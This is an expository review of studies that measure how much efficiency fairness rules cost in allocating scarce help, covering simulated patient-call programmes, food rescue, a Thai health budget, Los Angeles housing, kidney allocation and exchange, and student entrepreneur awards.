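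## Simulated health and aid programmes

A simulation estimates the loss from fairness for one programme, rather than bounding it for every programme of a given kind as a theorem does. Researchers give each simulated person a set of transition probabilities, run the utilitarian policy and a fair policy for the same number of rounds, and compare the totals. They repeat this with many random draws until chance hardly affects the averages, so the result depends almost entirely on the probabilities they started with.

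### Early attempts to spread the calls

In 2020, Prins and colleagues found that policies based on the Whittle index tended to give all the help to a few patients. Herlihy and colleagues confirmed this in a simulated programme where a planner could call one of two patients each day for 365 days. In 515 of 1,000 randomly generated pairs, one patient's index was always higher, so the planner called the same patient every day.

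Mate, Perrault and Tambe (2021) changed the reward so that a patient who had probably lapsed counted as a very large loss. This favours phoning patients before they reach that point, but it guarantees nobody a call. Prins and colleagues kept the ordinary index and reserved some calls for patients who had not yet received one in the current period.

Herlihy and colleagues tested both ideas in a simulation of 100 patients over 180 rounds. The changed reward kept 85.1% of the Whittle policy's gain over making no calls, but it made the distribution of calls hardly any fairer. The concentration of calls was 95.8 on a scale where the Whittle policy is 100 and strict turn-taking is 0.

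Reserved calls did better. The version that guaranteed every patient a call in each 18-round period, with the reserved calls placed at random within the period, kept 90.8% of the gain and also lowered concentration to 74.1. Making all the reserved calls at the end of the period kept 87.4% of the gain, and making them all at the start kept 86.1%. When they are all made at the start, they fill the first five rounds, so the planner cannot choose patients by need in those rounds.

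### ProbFair, a guaranteed chance in every round

Herlihy and colleagues' own method, ProbFair, chooses each patient's fixed chance of a call, p, with a formula for the share of time she would spend in the good state in the long run:

f(p) = q / (q + d),

where q is her chance per round of recovering and d her chance of lapsing, each averaged over rounds with and without a call. The planner then proceeds as follows:

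1. Work out f for every patient. It always has one of two shapes: either each extra bit of chance helps less than the last, or each helps more.
2. Try many ways of splitting the budget between the patients with the first shape and those with the second.
3. Among patients with the first shape, spread the calls until moving a little chance from one patient to another no longer helps. Among those with the second, give everyone either the minimum or the maximum chance, with at most one patient in between.
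4. Keep the best split. In each round, draw exactly K patients in such a way that each comes up with her assigned chance.

Suppose a phone programme has 100 patients like A and 100 like B, the invented patients from earlier, and can make ten calls a week. With no calls, 66.7 patients would be listening in an average week.

| Minimum weekly chance | Chance for A | Chance for B | Average listeners | Share of gain lost |
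|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0% | 76.2 | 0 |
| 2% | 8% | 2% | 76.0 | 3.0% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 75.3 | 10.3% |

The 2% minimum lowers total reward by 0.4%, and even the plain lottery in the last row lowers it by only 1.3%, because most listeners would have listened anyway.

ProbFair performs badly in this example, with or without a minimum. It ignores who has lapsed, so with no minimum about 60% of its calls go to A patients who are already listening. Phoning ten lapsed A patients every week would raise the average to 86.7 listeners, a gain of 20 instead of 9.6. In Herlihy and colleagues' simulation, ignoring patients' states reduced the gain by only 2.6%, probably because their planner observes a patient's state only when it contacts her, so the Whittle policy also has to rely on estimates. A service that sees every week who has listened, as ARMMAN does, could lose far more by using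 ProbFair.

In the reported results, the reserved-call method with random timing also beats ProbFair on both gain and concentration, whether the minimum is 10 or 18 calls per patient. But ProbFair, unlike the reserved-call method, is proven to come within any chosen margin of the best long-run reward achievable with fixed call probabilities. Both methods are much more efficient than treating everyone alike, whether by strict turn-taking, which kept 57.0% of the gain, or by a plain lottery, which kept 50.0%.

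How a rule counts calls also matters. Herlihy and colleagues studied a rule that requires a minimum number of calls but leaves their timing open, using a programme small enough to solve exactly, with two patients and six rounds. The optimal planner made the compulsory calls at the very beginning or end. A patient who lapses on the last day has almost no effect on the programme's overall results, so the planner can leave a required call until then with little loss, but a call that late also does little for the person who receives it.

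The sleep-apnoea simulation models patients who should use a machine that keeps their airway open with pressurised air every night, but many use it too little. Herlihy and colleagues adapted a published model of patients' habits and counted a patient as adhering if she used the machine for at least four hours a night. They simulated ten cohorts of 100 patients, each with a different share of patients who tended not to adhere. The planner could support 20 patients in each of 180 rounds.

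On average, ProbFair kept 79.8% of the Whittle policy's gain and reduced concentration to 59.7, about two fifths of the way to strict turn-taking. Total reward fell as the share of non-adhering patients rose, but the percentage of the gain that ProbFair kept hardly changed. Results for invented patients were nearly the same, at 80.7% and 59.0. The model assumed the same strength of support for everyone, apart from random noise, so this stability might not hold if one kind of patient responded much better than another.

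### Sharing a budget between groups

Killian and colleagues aim for equal outcomes between groups, with an algorithm that works on two levels. The lower level estimates how much total reward a group could achieve with a given number of calls per round. The upper level decides how many calls each group gets. For max-min fairness it works like pouring water into a vessel with an uneven floor, where the lowest parts fill first:

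1. Start with no calls for any group.
2. Estimate the average reward per member in each group.
3. Give one call per round to the group with the lowest average, and estimate that group's reward again.
4. Repeat until no calls are left. In the simulated programme, phone the patients with the highest Whittle indices within each group.

To maximise Nash welfare, the planner gives each call to the group whose total reward it would raise by the largest percentage. Assigning calls one at a time in this way maximises the Nash welfare of the estimated rewards, because each further call to a group adds no more to its estimated reward than the one before.

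To show how the two objectives behave, Killian and colleagues invented a programme with 100 patients, 20 rounds and five groups. Their transition probabilities imply these long-run shares of time in the good state:

| Group | Members | Never called | Called every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 7% | 99% |
| B | 25 | 5% | 95% |
| C | 5 | 5% | 90% |
| D | 25 | 40% | 40% |
| E | 20 | 40% | 40% |

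Group C shows how strongly Nash welfare can favour small groups. Without calls, it has on average 0.25 members in the good state, and one call a round raises this to 1.10, more than four times as many. The same call adds more people in group B, but raises its number only 1.7 times, from 1.32 to 2.26. The uncorrected method therefore gave group C far too many calls. Once the planner resamples C up to 25 members, a call raises C by a factor of 1.68 and B by 1.72, so C no longer gains from being small. The correction assumes that a group five times as large, with five times the calls, would achieve about five times the reward. Killian and colleagues did not prove this, but their experiments supported it.

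With 20 calls a round, max-min fairness reduced the Gini index of the groups' average outcomes about twentyfold compared with the Whittle policy, and corrected Nash welfare reduced it about tenfold, with almost no loss of total reward in either case. With 33 calls, max-min fairness reduced total reward substantially.

The table shows why. Groups A, B and C are the worst off at first, and calls help them a great deal. Based on the long-run probabilities, about 17 calls a round are enough to bring all three up to 40%. D and E are then the worst off, so max-min fairness gives them every remaining call, although calls do nothing for them. This wastes about three calls a round with a budget of 20 and about 16 with a budget of 33. Nash welfare gives D and E no calls, because a call raises their total by 0%.

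Moving those 16 calls to A, B and C would help many patients and harm nobody in D or E. The wasteful policy is therefore not on the Pareto frontier, and protecting the worst off does not require the waste. Lexicographic max-min fairness, a stricter version, avoids the problem by turning to the next worst-off group once the planner cannot raise the worst-off group any further. Killian and colleagues mention this variant, but their algorithm keeps prioritising the group with the lowest average.

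### Mothers and patients with diabetes

Killian and colleagues simulated a maternal-health programme with 200 mothers and 60 calls a week for 20 weeks. Each mother was self-motivated, persuadable or a "lost cause", with a weekly reward of 1, 0.5 or 0 respectively. A call affected only persuadable mothers, giving them an average chance of 75%, 40% or 25% of becoming self-motivated, depending on which of three groups they belonged to. One group had 60% of the mothers and the others 20% each, and the researchers varied which group was largest. In every version, the fair policies lowered total reward by at most 15% and made the groups' outcomes two to four times as equal by the Gini index.

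This 15% loss is a share of total reward, so it must be a larger share of the gain. The simulation also assumed a generous budget. Staff could phone 30% of the mothers every week, whereas the calls in ARMMAN's field study covered only about 3% of the algorithm's group.

The diabetes simulation follows 300 patients of a digital health service for 20 months, with 75 interventions a month. Patients are divided into six groups by sex and three age ranges. Each patient is engaged, in the programme but not engaged, or has left permanently, and their blood sugar is either within the target range or above it. Support takes three months to affect blood sugar. The planner sets the weight of each month in the programme relative to each month with healthy blood sugar.

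Killian and colleagues report policies that kept 90% of the maximum efficiency gains and made outcomes three times as equal. When the objective was blood sugar alone, or gave blood sugar and engagement equal weight, the fair policies were practically as efficient as the Whittle policy, and max-min fairness distributed outcomes 1.5 and 2.5 times as equally, respectively. They also estimated that careful planning could reach an example target with roughly half the resources needed by a rule that helps the patients with high blood sugar who have waited longest, which they used as a stand-in for current practice. In this model, careful planning would improve efficiency far more than fairness would reduce it.

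### Food rescue and separate budgets for regions

In food rescue, the planner sends messages to volunteers, but the service is meant to help the people who receive the food. In *Contextual Budget Bandit for Food Rescue Volunteer Engagement*, Tang, Raman and colleagues (2025) worked with 412 Food Rescue, an American organisation whose volunteers carry surplus food from shops and restaurants to groups that serve poor communities. An app notifies volunteers of each trip, and too many messages can drive them away. Under an earlier algorithm for choosing whom to notify, volunteers completed nearly 90% of trips in some central areas but only 40% in some outer suburbs. Downtown had 720 volunteers nearby, while the least favoured region had 85.

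In their model, each volunteer is an arm that is either active or inactive, and each round brings a donation from a randomly chosen region. The planner sets a separate number of notifications for each region, subject to an overall average. Flexible budgets can raise total reward even when the planner ignores fairness. In an extreme example with 100 volunteers and an average of one notification per round, a valuable trip comes up once in 100 rounds. Saving all the notifications for that trip earns about 100 times as much reward as sending one every round.

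For fairness, Tang and colleagues divide the average reward in the worst-served region by the average over all trips, and require this ratio to stay above a floor. They propose two main ways to find the budgets:

- COcc solves a relaxed problem, in which the budget holds only on average, and copies its division between regions. It is fast, but in one constructed case it achieves only five sixths of the best reward.
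- Mitosis treats each possible division of the budget as an arm of a second bandit. It begins with all divisions in one bundle, takes out the most promising, and tests these by simulation.

The comparison used real volunteer data, with a sample of 50 volunteers, three regions and an average budget of five notifications. Reward fell as the fairness floor rose. Of the algorithms compared, Mitosis kept the most reward at each level of fairness, and COcc fell further behind when the floor was strict. Part of the apparent loss from fairness under COcc is therefore due to the algorithm. With 1,000 volunteers and a budget of 200, however, Mitosis had not finished after 12 hours, while COcc took less than a minute, so a large organisation may have to use COcc and accept the extra loss.

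The fairness ratio can rise without any region being better served. If two equally common regions complete 90% and 40% of their trips, the ratio is 0.4/0.65, or about 0.62. Letting the first region fall to 60% would raise the ratio to 0.8 without delivering any more meals in the second. A planner who maximises total reward would do this only when helping the second region was too difficult, but that is when a strict floor on the ratio is most likely to cause waste. A minimum completion rate for each region would avoid this problem.

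Tang and colleagues also cite *Group Fairness in Predict-then-Optimize Settings for Restless Bandits* (Verma, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which requires fair outcomes across groups. In a predict-then-optimise setting, the planner first predicts people's transition probabilities from data and then plans as if the predictions were right. Most of the simulations in this section skip the prediction step and give the planner the true probabilities.

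### Completion targets when people have deadlines

In *Outcome-Fair Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Stochastic Deadline Scheduling*, Sharma and Meshram (2026) guarantee each class of user a minimum long-run completion rate. Their main example is a charging station for electric cars, where each waiting car needs a number of hours of charging and must leave by a deadline. They suggest that patient scheduling has the same structure. They argue that reserving a share of charging time for each class would guarantee access but not outcomes, because a class could receive its full share and still miss most of its deadlines.

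To enforce the target, the planner keeps a running count of how far each class has fallen behind. If the target is 80% and only six of ten cars in a class finish on time, that class is two cars behind. The further behind a class is, the more the planner adds to its cars' Whittle indices, which raises their priority. This helps the class catch up without the planner having to solve a new planning problem every hour.

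In the car-charging study, the trade-off between fairness and profit shrank as the number of chargers increased. The unequal treatment under the ordinary index also shrank, in an example with 50 places in the queue and 20 to 40 chargers. In that example, cars in the disadvantaged class need 7 to 12 hours of charging but leave within 1 to 5 hours, so no policy could finish charging any of them. Any completion target above zero would be impossible to meet, and the priority added to meet it would keep growing, taking chargers from cars that could finish. A health service that set recovery targets for patients who cannot recover would have the same problem. As in Jabbari and Wang's lending model, the efficiency measure is the operator's profit, not the users' benefit.

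### A regional health budget in Thailand

The largest simulation here, from *Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Songserm, Pitakaso and colleagues, 2026), models Health Region 10 in north-eastern Thailand, which has 4.6 million inhabitants. Every quarter for five simulated years, one program divides a budget between nutrition, mental health, behavioural risks such as smoking, and accident prevention. Four other programs choose the measures, such as school meals or screening for depression. A coordinator scales back any plan that breaks the spending or equity limits.

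The programs learn by trial and error on 460,000 simulated people. These people adopt a healthier habit when its benefits, their neighbours' example and easy access outweigh the cost and effort. Songserm and colleagues drew 100,000 sets of values for these influences and kept the 1,000 that best reproduced the region's health records. They held back the data for 2022 and 2023, and the simulation's predictions for those years correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with what happened.

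"Safe" refers to three checks on each new policy. The policy must differ only slightly from the previous one and must beat the historical budget even under pessimistic assumptions about behaviour, and a committee of experts can reject or change it. The checks stopped 47 policies, including some that relied on coercion or on equipment that rural clinics did not have.

The search produced a Pareto frontier of 127 policies with three objectives: disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) averted, DALYs averted per unit of spending, and equality. A DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. Equality was measured by the Gini index of health improvements across five socioeconomic groups. The most equal policy had an index of 0.132, compared with 0.247 for a policy that targeted people at high risk, but it averted 16.3% fewer DALYs.

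The 16.3% is a share of what the programme achieves, so it resembles a share of gain lost. The four problems together cause the loss of about 2.5 million DALYs a year in the region, so the same loss is only about 1% of the total burden over five years. The index also measures inequality in health improvements, not in levels of health. If rich and poor gained equally, it would be zero, even though the poor would remain as far behind as before.

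Songserm and colleagues recommend a compromise that averts 847,293 DALYs with an inequality index of 0.187. Past allocations averted 631,842 DALYs with an index of 0.243. The compromise averts 34% more DALYs and is also more equal because past budgets were far from the frontier. This does not show that greater equality never requires giving up some health.

Other runs suggest that the 16.3% is a rough figure. When the programs optimised for health alone, they averted 821,457 DALYs, 3% fewer than under the compromise. Optimising for one goal should do at least as well on that goal as optimising for three, so the search must have missed better policies. Without the safety checks, the programs found a policy that was better on both counts, with 867,142 DALYs averted and an index of 0.173, so safety limits also account for some lost reward. Budgets on the frontier ranged from 17.1 to 23.4 billion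 baht. If the two policies behind the 16.3% had different budgets, some of the gap came from spending rather than fairness.

The region also tried the system for a year in Yasothon, a province of 547,000 people, where local officials adapted its recommendations. A combined health score rose by 23.1 points, against 2.4 in neighbouring Roi Et, which kept its usual policies. Yasothon averted 42.8 DALYs per million baht, close to the 45.3 in the simulation. Songserm and colleagues attribute the shortfall to late starts, staff training, poor rural connections and lower compliance than they had assumed. The trial compared only two provinces and did not assign them at random, so other differences between them could explain part of the improvement. Neither province followed a utilitarian policy, so the trial cannot show how much total health was given up for equality.

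### When fairness is cheap

The table compares the simulations for which there is a numerical estimate of the loss.

| Simulation | People | Budget per round | Rounds | Fairness rule | Loss | Gain in fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herlihy and colleagues, invented patients | 100 | 20 calls | 180 | 10% minimum chance | 19% of gain | Concentration falls from 100 to 60 |
| Same, sleep apnoea | 100 | 20 patients | 180 | Minimum chance | 20% of gain | Concentration falls from 100 to 60 |
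| Killian and colleagues, invented patients | 100 | 20 calls | 20 | Max-min | Almost none | Gini index about 20 times lower |
| Same, maternal health | 200 | 60 calls | 20 | Max-min or Nash | At most 15% of total | Gini index 2 to 4 times lower |
| Same, diabetes | 300 | 75 interventions | 20 | Max-min or Nash | About 10% of maximum gain | 3 times as equal |
| Songserm and colleagues | 460,000 | Quarterly share of regional budget | 20 | Equal health improvements | 16% of DALYs averted | Gini index falls from 0.247 to 0.132 |

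Most of the losses are between 10% and 20%, but this similarity is partly coincidental because the percentages are shares of different quantities and the rules require different amounts of fairness. The mechanisms behind the losses are more informative than their sizes.

A fixed guarantee of access reduces efficiency less when the budget is larger, because it takes up a smaller share of that budget. For 200 patients, a 2% minimum requires four calls a week, which is 40% of a budget of ten calls but 10% of a budget of 40. Sharma and Meshram's trade-off also eased with more capacity. Under max-min fairness, however, a larger budget increased the loss because the extra calls went to groups that could not use them. A larger budget therefore reduces the loss only if the people whom the rule favours can still benefit.

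How people respond matters even more, and it affects outcome rules more than access rules. Unlike a simple max-min rule, an access rule limits how much of the budget can go to people who do not benefit. Suppose groups D and E in Killian and colleagues' example had started at 4% instead of 40%. They would have been the worst off from the beginning, so max-min fairness would have given them every call and the programme would have achieved nothing. Strict turn-taking would have given them 45% of the calls, matching their share of patients, and left the rest for patients who respond.

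How much harm this can do depends on the size of the protected group. If each patient can use at most one call a round, five unresponsive patients can take up at most five calls, while 45 can take up the whole budget. Under Nash welfare, by contrast, small groups get too much unless the planner corrects for their size.

### When the probabilities are assumed

In the diabetes model, Killian and colleagues took patients' background progress from insurance records and their drop-out rates from a national prevention programme, but they had no public data on how much digital support helps. They assumed that it raises the monthly chance of reaching healthy blood sugar by 25% for the youngest patients, 50% for the middle group and 75% for the oldest. A month of engagement therefore raises the chance from 7.1% to 8.9% in one of the youngest groups, a gain of 1.8 percentage points, and from 8.5% to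 14.8% in one of the oldest, a gain of 6.3 points. The loss from fairness depends on this difference in gains, most of which comes from the assumption.

The example of invented patients A and B shows how sensitive the result can be to an assumed probability. Moving one call from A to B loses 1.17 weeks in the long run, assuming that a B patient who is listening has a 50% chance of continuing without a call. If the true chance were 80%, a call to B would add 1.67 weeks instead of 0.83, and the move would lose only 0.33 weeks. A simulation that assumed 50% would then overstate the loss by a factor of 3.5, and running it again would not reveal the mistake.

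The margins of error in these studies do not cover this risk. Herlihy and colleagues report ProbFair's share of the gain to within about 0.3 points, over 100 runs. That margin measures random variation between runs that assume the probabilities are known and never change. Herlihy and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions are likely to fail in practice.

Errors can also differ between groups. If a service has rarely phoned B patients, it has little evidence of how they respond, and a cautious prediction may underestimate their response. The planner would then phone them even less and collect even less evidence. A simulation that uses the same prediction both to choose the policy and to score it would show a large loss in total benefit from helping B patients, when that loss might only reflect how rarely the service had phoned them.

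## Estimates from the records of real services

A simulation may have to assume how people respond to help, but a service that has run for years can estimate this from its own records. But each person's record contains only one outcome. If a homeless woman received a rent subsidy in 2016, nobody knows how she would have fared in supportive housing, or with no housing at all. To evaluate a policy that the service never ran, researchers have to estimate these missing outcomes.

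### Valuing a policy that nobody has tried

Suppose a housing service has 100 flats and 200 clients, half of them with high needs. Case managers gave 80 flats to high-need clients and 20 to low-need clients. Two years later, these numbers had stayed out of homelessness:

| Clients | With a flat | Without a flat |
|---|---|---|
| High need | 48 of 80 (60%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Low need | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |

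The flats raise the success rate by 30 percentage points for high-need clients and by 10 for low-need clients. When the two groups are combined, however, the flats appear to do harm, because the case managers gave most of them to people who were likely to struggle. Of the 100 clients with a flat, 66 succeeded, compared with 70 of the 100 without one.

There are three common ways to value a new policy from such records. Take the policy of giving all the flats to high-need clients. The direct method predicts each client's outcome from those of similar clients, which gives 60 successes among the high-need clients and 80 among the others. The total is 140, compared with 136 under the case managers' policy. Reweighting uses only the clients whose actual treatment matches the new policy, and counts each as 1/e people, where e is the chance that someone like them received that treatment. Here e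 is 80% for both kinds of client, so the 48 and 64 observed successes count as 60 and 80, again 140 in total. The doubly robust method combines the two:

value = (1/n) Σᵢ [ m(xᵢ, π(xᵢ)) + 1{tᵢ = π(xᵢ)} × (yᵢ − m(xᵢ, tᵢ)) / e(tᵢ | xᵢ) ].

In this formula, xᵢ stands for the recorded characteristics of person i, tᵢ for the treatment she received, yᵢ for her outcome and π(xᵢ) for her treatment under the new policy. The function m predicts outcomes, and the second term corrects those predictions using their errors among people whose treatment matches the new policy. With enough data, the estimate is accurate if either m or e is correct.

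All three methods need assumptions, which *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues, 2023) sets out for a study of housing in Los Angeles. The most demanding is that people with the same recorded characteristics who received different treatments would have fared equally well on average if they had all received the same one. This fails if case managers act on something they don't record. Suppose the 80 high-need clients with flats also had relatives nearby, and half of them would have stayed out of homelessness without the flats. The flats then raised their chances by 10 percentage points instead of 30, and nobody could discover this from the records, however many there were.

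Past practice must also have given every kind of person some chance of every treatment. If only one of the 100 low-need clients had received a flat, reweighting would count that client as 100 people. This requirement matters most for fair policies, which often direct help to people the service used to pass over.

A treatment must also mean the same thing in every record. Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues count supportive housing in Los Angeles as two resources because on-site support differs between two kinds of tenancy. Finally, future clients must resemble past ones, or the estimates will describe a population the service no longer serves.

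### Housing in Los Angeles

In 2024 more than 75,000 people in Los Angeles County were homless, and the county had about 28,600 units of permanent housing for them, many already occupied. Case managers have relied on a questionnaire that scores a person's vulnerability from 0 to 17. The guideline is supportive housing for a score of 8 or more, a short-term rent subsidy for 4 to 7, and only services, such as street outreach or emergency shelter, for a score below 4. These thresholds don't depend on how many units are available or who benefits most from them. In 2020 the organisation behind the questionnaire called for alternatives.

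Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues replace the thresholds with prices. For each person they estimate the chance of avoiding a return to homelessness with each resource, and subtract a capacity price for that resource:

score of resource t = m(x, t) − λₜ.

Each person joins the queue for the resource with the highest score, and each vacancy goes to the first person in that resource's queue. The capacity price λₜ has the same role as the price of a call in the Whittle index. A linear program sets the prices so that the number of people assigned to each resource fits the supply. Los Angeles had enough rent subsidies for 14.2% of people and enough supportive housing for 8.7%.

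A fairness rule changes the scores in one of two ways. To equalise access, the planner adds a second price for each group and resource, which can be positive or negative. To equalise outcomes, the planner instead multiplies the estimated chances of everyone in a group by a weight. Here is an invented client, with all scores in percentage points:

| | Services only | Rent subsidy | Supportive housing |
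|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of success | 50 | 62 | 75 |
| Capacity price | 0 | 8 | 22 |
| Score | 50 | 54 | 53 |
| Score with a 2-point discount on supportive housing for her group | 50 | 54 | 55 |
| Score with her group's chances multiplied by 1.1 | 55 | 60.2 | 60.5 |

Without a fairness rule, she joins the queue for a rent subsidy, and with either rule she joins the queue for supportive housing. These group prices and weights come from the multipliers of the fairness constraints.

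Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues tested the method on the records of 63,764 people whom the county assessed between 2015 and 2019. They learned the policy from the first three years and tested it on the last two. Success meant that a person did not enrol in an emergency shelter, a similar refuge or street outreach within two years. They filled in the missing outcomes in the test years with predictions from separate models fitted to all five years of records.

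| Policy | Success rate | Share of the best possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| No housing for anyone | 54.25% | 0 |
| Existing practice | 59.46% | 57% |
| Thresholds on the vulnerability score, fitted to the data | 59.80% | 60% |
| New policy, no fairness rule | 62.53% | 90% |
| New policy, priority in access | 62.51% | 90% |
| New policy, priority in outcomes | 62.53% | 90% |
| Same method with perfect foresight | 63.45% | 100% |

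The new policy would keep roughly 500 more people a year out of homelessness than existing practice. Priority in access lowered the success rate by 0.02 percentage points. This is a price of fairness of 0.03%, or 0.24% of the gain from housing. Priority in outcomes did not measurably lower the success rate.

These efficiency losses are for rules weaker than parity. Priority in access requires that each non-white group be at least as likely as white clients to receive each kind of housing, and priority in outcomes requires that each non-white group's average outcome be at least as good as that of white clients. Existing practice already satisfied the outcome rule, and so did the best new policy without a fairness rule. Adding the outcome rule therefore caused no efficiency loss, but requiring exactly equal outcomes might still reduce efficiency.

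The outcome rule also does not address the complaint that prompted it. In 2018 the county's homelessness authority reported that Black residents received supportive housing at about the same rate as others but returned to homelessness more often. The rule compares averages over everyone in each group, most of whom get no housing, so it can be satisfied even if Black tenants fare worse than white tenants.

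Without a fairness rule, the new policy had a higher success rate than existing practice but gave Black clients slightly less supportive housing relative to white clients. With priority in access, it did better than existing practice on both measures. Requiring fairness lowered the success rate only a little, partly because the most vulnerable people also tended to benefit most from housing, so favouring need and maximising success led to many of the same choices.

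The evidence is weaker than the two decimal places suggest. The models used to choose the policy and those used to score it were fitted to overlapping records, so anything case managers knew but did not record would bias both. In tests on artificial data, policies based on the wrong kind of outcome model generally fell short of the best result even with a great deal of data. An error of that kind could easily exceed 0.02 points.

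The policy also assigns each person to a queue on arrival. In a simulation, average waits were 18 to 30 days, compared with 213 to 373 days in the historical records. The queues are short partly because most people learn at once that they will not get housing, and do not wait for it.

### Kidneys from the waiting list

Kidney researchers used penalties to enforce fairness before the Los Angeles study did. In 2012, 34,837 people joined the US kidney waiting list and only 10,851 left it with a transplant. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2013), in *Fairness, Efficiency, and Flexibility in Organ Allocation for Kidney Transplantation*, designed point systems that rank patients when a deceased donor's kidney becomes available. They started with the life-years each patient would gain from a transplant and subtracted penalties derived from the fairness constraints, such as a minimum share of transplants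 for an age group. They then fitted a simple points formula to the result so that doctors and patients could follow the ranking. Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues point out that this method treats the gains from treatment as known.

One of their point systems produced 8% more life-years than a system that US policymakers had recently proposed, while using the same criteria and meeting the same fairness constraints. Relaxing certain constraints increased life-years by as much as 30%. The price of fairness is measured relative to the more efficient policy, so a 30% increase corresponds to a loss of 0.3/1.3, or 23%. The price relative to a purely utilitarian policy could be higher, because relaxing some constraints leaves others in place.

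### Kidney exchange

Some patients have a relative who is willing to donate a kidney but is medically incompatible with them. In a kidney exchange, two or three such pairs swap donors. A donor without a paired patient can also start a chain, in which each patient's donor gives to the next patient. Efficiency here is measured mostly by the number of transplants, so researchers can compare rules on past pools of patients without estimating how each person would respond to treatment.

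A kidney exchange that maximises the number of transplants tends to pass over highly sensitised patients, whose antibodies rule out at least 80% of donors. Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm (2014), in *Price of Fairness in Kidney Exchange*, studied the strictest fairness rule, which matches as many of these patients as possible and only then maximises the total number of transplants. They proved that in large pools this rule gives up at most 2/33 of the transplants (about 6%), and about 1.5% with the blood types of the US population.

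The loss is small because it comes almost entirely from pairs in which the patient has blood type O and the donor has type AB. These pairs are rare, since only about 4% of Americans have type AB. An O patient can accept a kidney only from an O donor, and an AB donor can give only to an AB patient, so the efficient solution leaves all these pairs out. Including a pair with a highly sensitised patient means breaking up other swaps, for a net loss of one pair.

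Dickerson and colleagues then applied the strict rule to 73 real match runs of the US national exchange between October 2010 and August 2013. About half the runs lost nothing, but some lost a great deal:

| Loss under the strict rule | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange's own points total | 2.76% | 19.04% |
| Share of matched patients | 4.09% | 33.33% |
| Number of matched patients | 0.55 | 4 |

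Small pools explain much of the difference between theory and data. A run that can match only three patients loses a third of them if one swap falls through. The theorem also requires that more than 60% of patients not be highly sensitised, but in the real exchange roughly 60% were highly sensitised. It leaves out chains too, although *Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective with Application to Kidney Exchange* (2017) later showed that the theoretical loss of efficiency stays small when exchanges use them.

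The losses were larger once Dickerson and colleagues allowed for the many planned transplants that never happen. When the chance of failure varied widely between matches, the strict rule lost nearly all of the expected benefit in some runs, because it required matches for highly sensitised patients that were very unlikely to succeed. A milder rule puts extra weight on transplants for highly sensitised patients, and raising that weight traces out a Pareto frontier. With no failures, all points on that frontier averaged about 9.3 to 9.9 matched patients per run, of whom about 2.9 to 3.8 were highly sensitised. The exchange's own scoring points already favoured these patients somewhat, so the loss measured in them understates the distance from a neutral baseline.

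Each of these estimates ignores later match runs. A patient who is easy to match may lose little by waiting for the next run, unless her health is failing. *Fair Matching in Dynamic Kidney Exchange* (2019) warns that strict priority for highly sensitised patients may disadvantage those who cannot wait, and finds a theoretical advantage in putting time-critical patients first. Adding up the losses from separate runs therefore doesn't give the loss over several years.

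Zhang, Dai and Li (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Kidney Exchange and Kidney Paired Donation*, studied a rule that requires white and non-white patients at each level of sensitisation to have similar chances of a match. The strict version lets those chances differ by half a patient divided by the size of the larger group, and the loose version by half a patient divided by the size of the smaller. They simulated pools of 80 white and 20 non-white pairs. In the most sensitised category, which had 8 white and 2 non-white patients, the permitted gaps were about 6 percentage points under the strict version and 25 under the loose one. The strict version reduced total benefit across the pool by about 6.3%, and the loose version by 0.7%.

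For very large pools with realistic blood types, Zhang and colleagues calculated that the fairness rule would reduce efficiency by less than 1%, because the planner can nearly always replace one patient with another of the same blood type and sensitisation. They also sampled donors and patients from 77,073 US transplant records, but did not report the loss of efficiency for this sample, only how the rule changed people's chances of a match. The loss again depends on the size of the pool, which suggests that merging small exchanges could reduce it as well as increase the number of transplants.

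### Awards for student entrepreneurs

A fairness rule can keep a service from reaching the frontier, as Viviano and Bradic found when they applied their method to a training programme for student entrepreneurs in North America. The data cover 335 finalists, about 27% of them women, of whom 53% received the award. They measured success by whether a finalist worked in the start-up after the programme ended. Because the awards were not random, they adjusted for the finalists' characteristics and an interviewer's score. They compared rules that could give at most 150 awards.

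| Rule | Women | Men | All finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total, may use gender | 37.6% | 27.2% | 30.0% |
| Highest total, may not use gender | 28.8% | 28.5% | 28.6% |
| May not use gender, and must help women at least as much as men | 33.1% | 26.5% | 28.3% |
| On the frontier, with chances of an award as equal as possible | 43.3% | 20.8% | 26.8% |

The percentages are estimated success rates, and the last column weights them by the numbers of women and men. The third rule has the most explicit protection for women, but both women and men do worse under it than under the first rule, which has none, largely because of the ban on using gender. A planner who cannot take gender into account can help women only by favouring characteristics that women have more often, and this misdirects some awards. If the law forbids the use of gender, the first rule is not available, and its results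 show only what is lost because of the ban.

The rule in the last row reduces the total by 10.6%. When fairness was instead measured by envy between women and men, the first rule was the fairest efficient one, so fairness did not reduce the total. The 10.6% may be too high because Viviano and Bradic limited how long their software could search for the fair rules.

The comparison is fragile because there are so few finalists. The gap between the first and third rules is about four women and two men. When Viviano and Bradic let the rules depend on a different set of characteristics, men did slightly better under the third rule than under the first, so neither rule dominated the other.

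### Improving both goals at once

In Los Angeles, the new policy with priority in access would raise the success rate by 3.05 points over existing practice, even though the priority itself would lower it by 0.02 points. Existing practice was well inside the frontier, so the service could increase both efficiency and fairness, as the Thai health region could in the simulation of its budget.

For the kidney waiting list, the trade-off between efficiency and fairness matters sooner. Better design added 8% to the life-years gained without relaxing any fairness constraint, but relaxing some of them could add up to 30%. A committee that had already made the 8% improvement would still have to decide whether to relax fairness constraints to gain more life-years.

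A manager needs to compare the fair policy with current practice when deciding whether to replace the present rule, and she needs to know the price of fairness when deciding how strict the new rule should be. If she reported only the comparison with current practice, a wasteful fairness rule could pass as a success because it improved on a poor starting point.

Current practice may also look inefficient because the chart leaves out something the service values. The vulnerability score in Los Angeles favours people with disabilities and long histories of homelessness. A case manager might house a dying man for his last months even though the flat hardly changes his chance of returning to a shelter. That decision looks wasteful on a chart of success rates and racial fairness. Before replacing a practice, a service should ask the people who run it what they were trying to achieve.

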